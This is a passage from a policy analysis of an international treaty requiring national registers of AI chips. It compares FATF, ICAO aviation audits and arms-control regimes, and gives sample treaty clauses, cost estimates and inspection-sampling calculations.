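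The United States has never been on the list. In 2016 assessors gave it the lowest grade for its rules on beneficial ownership, but its other scores were good enough to avoid listing. Congress then passed a law requiring companies to report their owners to the Treasury, and FATF raised the grade in 2024. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so a chip register that needed the true owners of American companies would have to collect the names itself.

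### Aviation audits

A country's airlines fly over other countries and carry their citizens, so other governments have an interest in whether that country's regulator is competent. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets safety standards under the Chicago Convention of 1944 and audits the governments that apply them. Its auditors examine eight elements of a national oversight system. The table gives a possible equivalent of each for chips.

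| What ICAO checks | Equivalent for chips |
|---|---|
| Primary legislation | A law that requires owners to register chips |
| Operating regulations | Rules on forms, deadlines and identifiers |
| State system and functions | A regulator with legal powers and enough money |
| Qualified technical staff | Inspectors who can identify chips and read accounts |
| Guidance and tools | Inspection manuals and register software |
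| Licensing and certification | Approval of large data centres |
| Surveillance | Regular and surprise chip counts |
| Resolution of safety issues | Follow-up when chips are missing |

The auditors work through several hundred questions, and a country's score is the percentage it answers satisfactorily. The worldwide average has been close to 70% in recent years. Countries have tended to score lowest on qualified technical staff, so even in a mature system with published scores, passing a law is easier than hiring inspectors. If auditors find that a state cannot properly oversee its airlines, airports, aircraft or air traffic services, they may declare a "significant safety concern".

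ICAO also helps governments fix the problems its audits find. Trager and colleagues describe how, after an audit of the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained the regulator's staff on site, and France, Britain and Singapore donated courses. The country resolved its significant safety concern. The audit had already identified what the regulator was doing wrong, so this assistance had a much clearer purpose than a general training event.

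#### Mexico's downgrade and recovery

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) cannot ground an airline, but its member states can. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs its own assessments of whether foreign regulators meet ICAO standards. Because the FAA assesses the regulator, a well-run airline can suffer if its government employs too few inspectors.

In May 2021 the FAA found that Mexico's aviation regulator did not meet safety standards and moved the country from Category 1 to Category 2. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones, and American airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican flights under their own flight numbers. The FAA sent experts to help the regulator, and Mexico changed its aviation law in 2023. The FAA restored Category 1 that September.

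The penalty stranded no passengers, but it gave large Mexican companies a strong reason to want a better regulator at home. A chip treaty could do the same by letting companies in a country that fails its audit keep their existing chips while blocking large new purchases. Cloud companies that normally prefer light supervision would then have a reason to lobby for more inspectors.

The United States could impose this penalty alone because it controls its own airports and Mexican airlines badly need them. Other countries also rely on ICAO's standards. China, for example, recognises foreign crew licences only if the rules under which they were issued meet those standards. The United States and China therefore already judge foreign aviation regulators by the same international standards.

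It is harder to establish how much the audits have improved safety. Trager and colleagues note that the number of civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Flying became far safer, but better engines, navigation and pilot training must explain much of that, and ICAO did not start its audit programme until the 1990s.

### The 2023 proposal to certify countries for AI

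Trager and colleagues proposed a similar system for civilian AI. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify countries, not companies. To be certified, a country would need laws that met the standards and the capacity to enforce those laws. Its own regulator would deal with local firms, which would limit how much foreign officials learned about the firms' technology.

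Under one version of the standards, a country would have to license large AI models, the firms that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 chips. The data centres would have to account for all the chips they bought from manufacturers and refuse to serve unlicensed AI firms. The proposal also recommends exploring a registry of chip owners with a unique identifier for each chip, and suggests that the new organisation could track the chips' location and ownership. A national chip register would fit easily into such a system as another requirement for certification.

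A small country could ask the international organisation to monitor companies for it. The organisation would supply the technical staff, and the country would impose any penalties. For a country whose regulator has two employees, this would probably be cheaper and quicker than training a full team. The country would still need prosecutors willing to act on a foreign inspector's report.

#### Trade as the penalty

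Certified countries could enforce the standards by refusing to export chips and other inputs to uncertified countries, or by refusing to import products that contain AI developed there. Jones's idea of extra scrutiny for chip sales to countries with lax registration laws is a milder version of the export rule.

The proposal's most original feature is that a country might have to adopt these trade restrictions itself to be certified. Governments normally have a reason to leave sanctions to others, since imposing them costs their own exporters money. Under the proposal, a government that kept selling to an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate. The drafters acknowledge that if a key market left, others might follow, and the system could become voluntary or collapse.

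They also think the restrictions could comply with international trade law, which allows measures that protect safety or essential security interests. Safety measures must not discriminate arbitrarily between countries, so a certifying body would invite a legal challenge if it failed Malaysia for having too few inspectors but passed a friendlier country with the same number. Published criteria like ICAO's would make its decisions easier to defend.

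The import ban would be hard to apply to AI products. A customs officer can check where a machine was built, but often can't tell which country's AI wrote part of its software. Chips are easier to control because they are physical goods with few makers.

### Who could deny access to chips

The United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands could agree to allow sales of advanced AI chips only to countries with competent regulators. Their companies currently dominate the design and manufacture of these chips and the supply of the machines that make them, so most importers would find it hard to get large numbers elsewhere.

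This power is less durable than the FAA's. An airline that loses permission to fly to New York cannot get it from anyone else, but a country that cannot buy Nvidia's chips could turn to Huawei, even if Huawei's chips were worse. If a rival's chip did half the work of an H100, a country that wanted 10,000 H100s could buy 20,000 of the rival's chips instead. The country would need more space and electricity, and the rival would need enough chips left over after supplying its domestic customers. These limits may protect the leverage for some years, but a treaty meant to last for decades should not depend on them.

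An agreement with China would be the most reliable remedy. If the United States and China both sold chips only to certified countries, an importer with a weak regulator would have almost nowhere to buy them.

Customers and lenders could provide some leverage even if rival chips became plentiful. A large data centre in Johor needs foreign clients as well as hardware, so the United States, the European Union or Japan could forbid their companies to rent computing power from uncertified countries, whoever made the chips. Banks might also charge more to finance data centres in a country on a public list, as they may already do for countries on the FATF list. This is uncertain because researchers disagree considerably about the FATF list's effect.

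As with Belfield's plan, none of this would put much pressure on the United States. Taiwan could in theory refuse to make chips for American companies, but it depends on the United States for its security. Other countries could boycott AI services from American data centres, but they would lose access to many of the best models, so American compliance would be largely voluntary.

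## Drafting the obligation for AI chips

No system covered so far solves every part of the problem, so the drafters of a chip treaty would have to combine them. In the table, "result" means an obligation of result and "effort" means an obligation of conduct. Few of the texts are explicit about which type they impose, so that column gives the most likely reading.

| System | Whom it binds | Result or effort | National body's powers | Resourcing clause | Source of money | Reporting deadline | Outside check | Consequence of failure |
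|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *OHGOOD* (proposal) | States | Unclear | Investigate, prosecute | "Properly resource" | Unspecified | Owners: 7 days | International inspections | Peer pressure; fewer chips |
| MIRI draft (proposal) | States | Both | Unspecified for chips | None | Unspecified | 120 days, then every 90 | International inspectors | More monitoring, lost hardware, sanctions |
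| US export controls | Exporters and foreign buyers | Result | License, fine; visits abroad need consent | None | Congress | No routine report of holdings | Congress's audit office | Fines, refused licences |
| Chemical weapons | States | Mostly result | State decides | None | State decides | 90 days after year-end | OPCW inspections | Public record of missing laws |
| Nuclear safeguards | Mainly states without nuclear weapons | Result | State decides | None | State pays its own costs | 30 days after the month of a change | IAEA inspections | No assurance from the IAEA; board action |
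| Nuclear safety | States | Both | License, inspect, revoke | "Adequate" | State decides | At least every 3 years | Confidential peer review | Discussion |
| Torture prevention | States | Mostly result | Visit, interview | "Necessary" | State decides | No fixed state report | Visits by UN experts | Possible publication |
| Council of Europe AI convention | States | Both | "Necessary" powers | "Necessary" | State decides | Within 2 years, then periodic | Other parties | Discussion, once in force |
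| EU AI Act | EU states and companies | Result | Check AI systems | "Adequate" | State decides | Every 2 years, on resources | European Commission | Court proceedings |
| Arms Trade Treaty | States | Both | State decides | None | State decides; project grants | 31 May each year | None | Questions from other parties |
| Resolution 1540 | All UN members | Both | State decides | None | State decides | First report requested in 6 months | UN committee | None specified |
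| FATF | Governments, without a treaty | Both, scored separately | Supervise financial firms | "Adequate" | State decides | Evaluation about once a decade | Foreign assessors | Public list |
| Aviation | States | Result | License and inspect airlines | Auditors check staffing | State decides | No fixed date | ICAO and US audits | Block on new flights |

Six systems have an explicit resourcing clause. The last column varies most, from a block on new flights to a confidential discussion.

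### Two theories of compliance

Political scientists and lawyers disagree about how much such consequences matter. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that states generally intend to keep the treaties they sign. They concede that nobody can prove this but find it plausible for three reasons. Officials save time by following an existing rule instead of weighing its advantages and disadvantages again. Negotiators shape a treaty to fit their countries' interests. Governments, like people, also feel some obligation to obey the law.

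In this view, states usually fall short because the wording is ambiguous, they lack capacity, or changing an industry takes time, and seldom because they deliberately defy the treaty. Capacity matters most when a treaty is aimed at private conduct. Any state, however poor, can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but it needs a law, detailed regulations, and an agency with money and technical judgement to cut the sulphur dioxide from its power stations, and it would need the same to run a chip register.

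Chayes and Chayes cite the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances. Four years after its signature, only about half its members had fully reported their annual consumption of chlorofluorocarbons. Most of the others were developing countries that could not report fully without technical help.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that high compliance proves little, because governments choose which treaties to make and can choose easy ones. A school orchestra that stops rehearsing may still play few wrong notes if it switches to easier music. They define a treaty's depth as how much it changes what states would otherwise have done, and argue that deeper treaties need stronger punishment for violations.

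In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. Both gain if both cut tariffs, but each gains more in the short run by cheating while the other complies. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. The punishment for cheating is that both countries return to high tariffs. A 5% cut needs a threatened punishment of two periods, and even the threat of permanent punishment cannot support a cut of more than about 37%. For a chip treaty, the pattern matters more than the exact figures, which depend on the model's assumptions.

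The two camps interpret the Montreal Protocol differently. Downs and colleagues cite research finding that it mostly formalized emissions cuts that polluters were already prepared to make. If so, its success is little evidence that harder bargains would work.

Their most useful case for chips concerns oil tankers. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and ships discharged between three and thirty times the legal amount. Negotiators then required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water. Compliance was almost perfect, even though the tanks were expensive and reduced cargo space. A ship without the right certificate could be stuck in port, costing its operator about $20,000 a day. The new rule was also much easier to check, so the case supports better information as well as tougher penalties. The equivalent for chips would be to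 require an identifier on every chip before it leaves the factory, and to ban delivery to anyone who has not registered.

#### Which cases fit

Lack of capacity explains why some national nuclear authorities are weak, why the Kyrgyz aviation regulator improved after foreign training, and why some members of the Arms Trade Treaty paid their arrears once they had an office to handle them.

Ambiguous wording explains less of the noncompliance. The EU AI Act set an exact date for governments to name their authorities, and most missed it. Vague wording does more harm when it lets a government claim to comply, as the phrase "effective separation" let Japan do with its nuclear regulator before Fukushima.

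The chemical weapons record partly fits the theory of Downs and colleagues. Nearly every party has taken the easy step of naming a national authority, but about a third lack some of the basic laws. Mexico's aviation reforms and the financial laws that governments passed to stay off the FATF list fit better, since both followed a penalty or the threat of one. Iraq fits best, because it deliberately hid a weapons programme, and more training for its accountants would not have revealed it.

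Some failures fit neither theory well. A country with no chemical industry gives up little by banning chemical weapons and can get help drafting the law, yet many such countries have incomplete laws. Some members of the Arms Trade Treaty don't pay even small dues. The likelier cause is that governments give these duties low priority. Chayes and Chayes remark, in making a different point, that governments save their limited time for urgent matters. Although limited attention helps compliance when officials only have to carry on as before, it makes a parliament less likely to pass the new legislation a treaty requires.

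These cases cannot settle the dispute. As Simmons points out, states do not ratify treaties at random, and the statistical methods used to correct for this are highly imperfect. But the two theories apply to different countries. For a state with 200 chips, a register is a minor chore, so clear wording and practical help should be most of what it needs to comply. For the United States and China, a register means telling a rival how much computing power they have, and for Malaysia it could mean losing investment. Those three would need a stronger reason to comply.

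### Sample clauses

The numbers in the following clauses are starting points for negotiation, and most of them belong in an annex that the parties can change by vote. Chayes and Chayes note that many treaties handle technical details this way, which avoids a new round of ratification.

#### The duty to legislate

> A state may join this treaty once it has a law in force requiring every organisation on its territory, or under its effective control abroad, to register its AI chips and report each sale, rental, loss or destruction within seven days. The law shall bind public bodies as well as companies, and shall punish false or missing reports severely enough to deter large companies. It shall apply to all parts of a federal state without exception.

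This clause makes the law a condition of membership because many states joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and then never finished passing the laws it required. It is easy to check whether a law exists, but disputes about how well a state applies it would still depend on whether the state had exercised due diligence.

The main objection to such a rule is that it would delay membership. Under it, the United States could not have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention until at least October 1998, and the Convention might have about 130 members today instead of 193. A smaller membership would be acceptable for a chip treaty if the missing countries had few chips. It would be a serious problem if the US Congress failed to act, so the treaty should probably let the United States and China join on the same day.

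The last sentence of the clause follows the torture protocol, which covers all parts of federal states "without any limitations or exceptions". Some central governments would struggle to promise this. In Canada, a 1937 ruling established that signing a treaty does not let the federal parliament legislate on provincial matters. In the United States, Congress cannot order state officials to run a federal programme. A federal agency could still register companies' chips directly, so the difficult cases are computers owned by provincial governments or state universities. A treaty could let the central government collect figures on these computers by agreement with the regions, but should not excuse that government if a region refuses, because a company could then put its chips there.

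#### Powers and independence

> Each party shall name a national authority that may enter any place where it reasonably suspects that someone keeps AI chips, count and identify the chips, copy the records of owners, sellers and data centres, and impose fines. If a party's constitution requires a court's permission, the authority shall be able to obtain it without notifying the owner. No minister or agency responsible for promoting AI, data centres or exports shall choose the authority's inspections, propose its budget, or appoint or dismiss its head.

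This clause would fill the gap in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which gives no domestic agency powers over hidden chips. It also lists the decisions that a ministry promoting the industry may not make, because the nuclear convention's general wording on separating regulation from promotion did not lead Japan to move its nuclear regulator out of the industry ministry.

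Companies would object to the power of entry because data centres hold customers' data and inspectors could see equipment that competitors would like to know about. The clause therefore lets inspectors count and identify chips but gives them no right to read what the chips are computing. In small countries, the ministry that attracts data centres may employ the only officials who understand them, so an independent authority could start out less competent than the office it replaced. Sharing a regional authority would help these countries.

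#### Resources

> Each party shall give its national authority enough money, staff and equipment to carry out the random checks in Annex B and to search for unregistered chips. It shall employ at least one inspector for every 1,000 random checks a year, and at least one investigator for every 20,000 AI chips on its territory, with a minimum of two. It shall publish the authority's budget and staff numbers every year.

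The figure for inspectors comes from Shavit, who expected one person to verify at least 1,000 chips a year, especially if owners sent the chips to a central location. The separate quota for investigators matters more, because without it a government could meet the standard by hiring people to count chips that honest companies had already reported. The clause does not specify whether taxes or fees on owners should fund the authority, because either can work.

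Finance ministries dislike treaties that dictate staffing, with some reason. Software that compares customs data with company accounts might do the work of several investigators, in which case the quota would waste money. The treaty body could therefore accept an equivalent system in place of some staff. A government could also fill the posts with people who know nothing about chips, so the treaty body could give the authority's staff a practical test.

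#### Reports

> Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, each party shall send the treaty body its current register, listing the owner, renter, model, identifier and location of each chip. A party may report the chips of its armed forces and intelligence services as a single total, which shall not exceed 5% of the chips on its territory. The treaty body shall publish the date on which each report arrives. If a party's report is more than 90 days late, the other parties shall stop exporting AI chips to that party until the report arrives, unless that party has asked for help under the next article.

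Reports are quarterly, as in the MIRI draft, because an annual report would be too slow for chips that can leave a country within weeks of delivery. The export ban follows from Downs and colleagues' argument that a punishment works only if the violator loses at least as much as it gained by cheating. The exception for states that have asked for help follows Chayes and Chayes, since cutting off a country whose two officials are overwhelmed would not help them keep a register.

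The main objection is that the export ban would barely affect a country that makes its own chips, and in other countries it would punish honest cloud companies for their government's failings.

Military chips are the hardest part of this clause. Reporting only a total would keep their locations secret, and the treaty body could roughly check that total by subtracting the chips on the civilian register from manufacturers' delivery records. But armed forces may consider even the total a secret, while other states will worry about what the exempt chips are doing. In a country with 200,000 chips, the 5% limit would allow 10,000 military ones. If these were H100s running at half their top speed, they would need about a week to perform the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3. In a country with ten million chips, the limit would be 500,000. A fixed ceiling would be safer than a percentage, but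 the countries with the largest armed forces are the least likely to accept one.

#### Help for poorer states

> Each party with more than 100,000 AI chips on its territory shall pay $1 per chip each year into a common fund. If a low-income party with fewer than 10,000 chips asks for help, the fund shall pay the running costs of its national authority, including salaries. Several such parties may share one authority. The fund may suspend payments to an authority that stops filing reports.

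According to Chayes and Chayes, the Montreal Protocol was the first treaty whose parties committed to give developing countries significant money towards the extra costs of complying. This clause goes further by paying salaries, because short grants for training and software leave a regulator without staff to use either. If nearly all of the world's roughly 20 million AI chips were in countries above the threshold, the fund would collect about $20 million a year. That is more than the Arms Trade Treaty's trust fund received in its first ten years. The fund could support 40 small offices at $500,000 each.

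Donors will object that they would be paying forever, and that a government with a free regulator has no reason to fund one itself. The limit of 10,000 chips partly addresses this, since a country that attracts a large data centre can afford its own inspectors. The United States, probably the largest contributor, might also refuse to pay, which would be worse. The clause makes contributions compulsory for that reason, but countries often fail to pay their dues even when a treaty requires it.

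### What a national authority would cost

Suppose a country has 200,000 AI chips at 40 sites, or 5,000 a site on average. Its authority employs 30 people at $200,000 each, including offices and travel, and spends $2 million a year on the register's software and other systems. The annual cost is

30 × $200,000 + $2,000,000 = $8,000,000,

and dividing by 200,000 chips gives $40 a chip. That is 0.1% of the price of a $40,000 chip, or 0.5% over five years.

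The cost per chip depends heavily on the size of the country's stock.

| Assumption changed | Annual cost | Cost per chip |
|---|---|---|
| None | $8 million | $40 |
| Staff cost $50,000 each | $3.5 million | $17.50 |
| 60 staff | $14 million | $70 |
| Systems cost $6 million | $12 million | $60 |
| 20,000 chips, same office | $8 million | $400 |
| 2 million chips, same office | $8 million | $4 |

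The last two rows exaggerate the effect of scale, since a country would adjust the size of its office.

The number of inspectors needed also depends on the number of sites. If two inspectors spend three days at each of 40 sites twice a year, they use 480 working days, or a year's work for a little over two people. If the same 200,000 chips were spread across 2,000 small sites, sending two inspectors to each site for one day a year would take 4,000 working days, or about 18 people. A treaty that covers small clusters therefore costs much more to enforce, even for the same number of chips.

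### How many chips to check

The sampling formula that CNAS used follows from a short calculation. Suppose that 0.5% of the registered chips, 1,000 of the 200,000, are missing. Inspectors pick chips at random from the register and ask to see them. Each pick has a 99.5% chance of being a chip that is where it should be. The chance that *n* picks in a row all miss the problem is about 0.995 multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of finding at least one missing chip is

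1 − 0.995ⁿ.

For this to reach 95%, 0.995ⁿ must fall to 0.05. Taking logarithms,

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.995 = −2.996 / −0.00501 ≈ 598.

The exact number of checks needed is 597, because inspectors would not check the same chip twice. About 600 checks are therefore enough, or 15 per site on average. If each inspector makes 1,000 checks a year, two rounds would take up the time of little more than one of the authority's 30 staff, leaving most of the others free for investigations.

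The IAEA chooses its samples in much the same way. *IAEA Sampling Plan*, a training guide (Geist, 2017), gives the example of a power plant with 100 fuel assemblies, each containing 5.2 kilograms of uranium-235. Someone would need to take 15 assemblies to get 75 kilograms, the amount the IAEA treats as significant for this type of material. Inspectors who want a 50% chance of detecting the theft must measure five assemblies. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists 20%, 50% and 90% as common detection probabilities, so a 95% target for chips would be strict by nuclear standards.

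The number of checks depends on the share of chips missing and the confidence required.

| Registered chips missing | 50% chance of finding one | 90% chance | 95% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (2,000) | 70 | 230 | 300 | 460 |
| 0.5% (1,000) | 140 | 460 | 600 | 920 |
| 0.1% (200) | 690 | 2,300 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 0.05% (100) | 1,400 | 4,600 | 6,000 | 9,200 |

The size of the register by itself hardly affects the number of checks needed. A country with two million chips would also need about 600 checks to detect a 0.5% loss, but that loss would be 10,000 chips. To detect a loss of 1,000 chips, it would need about 6,000 checks.

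The formula assumes that an inspector always recognises a problem. The IAEA separates the chance of selecting a bad item from the chance of identifying it as bad. If an owner replaced the missing chips with convincing fakes and inspectors spotted only 80% of them, the effective share of detectable problems would fall from 0.5% to 0.4%, and the sample would have to grow to about 750.

Inspectors must also draw the sample from the whole register. If they saved on travel by choosing ten of the 40 sites at random and checking 60 chips at each, and all 1,000 missing chips belonged to one site, they would have only a 25% chance of going there. Owners should not know in advance which chips the inspectors want to check. Nuclear safeguards allow some unannounced routine inspections, and the IAEA sometimes visits several sites at once so that operators cannot move material between them to have it counted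 twice.

A clean sample of 600 shows only that the number of missing chips is probably below 1,000. One missing chip does not prove smuggling, since careless paperwork could easily produce an error rate of 0.5%. At that rate, inspectors would find about three errors in each sample and would need to investigate whether the errors had anything in common.

Checking what chips have been used for takes much larger samples. Shavit estimated that detecting a training run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days, anywhere in a world with ten million chips, would take 232,000 checks a year and about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. A register needs far fewer inspectors because it only has to show that chips are present.

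### Chips that nobody registered

Random checks cannot find a chip that was never registered, however large the sample, because inspectors draw the sample from the register.

Inspectors can reduce the problem at declared sites by also picking chips in the building at random and looking them up in the register. If a site had 5,000 registered chips and 1,000 unregistered ones, one chip in six would fail this check, and 17 picks would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. This costs almost nothing extra because the inspectors are already there.

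An undeclared building is much harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that finding hidden chips is the part of an AI agreement most likely to fail as the amount of hardware that matters gets smaller. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks odd on a building of its size. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. In one test, software that looked for data centres in satellite images found all those above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size.

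Those results assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think deliberate concealment could make it hard to rule out even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they stress that the evidence is thin and that intelligence agencies may do better. Company records are also incomplete. Epoch AI's data link 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the companies that own them. More work could probably identify the owners of many of the rest, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to remain unaccounted for.

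Nuclear inspectors face the same limit despite decades of practice. For 92 states in 2024, the IAEA could vouch only for the material they had declared, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

The investigators in the sample resources clause would therefore matter more than the inspectors. Most of their work would concern chips sold before the treaty, because new chips could be registered before they left the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if governments track all new chips, they need to search for hidden ones only when a state joins. Shavit expects older chips to matter less as newer ones overtake them, so the gap in the register should shrink as long as factories record every chip they ship.
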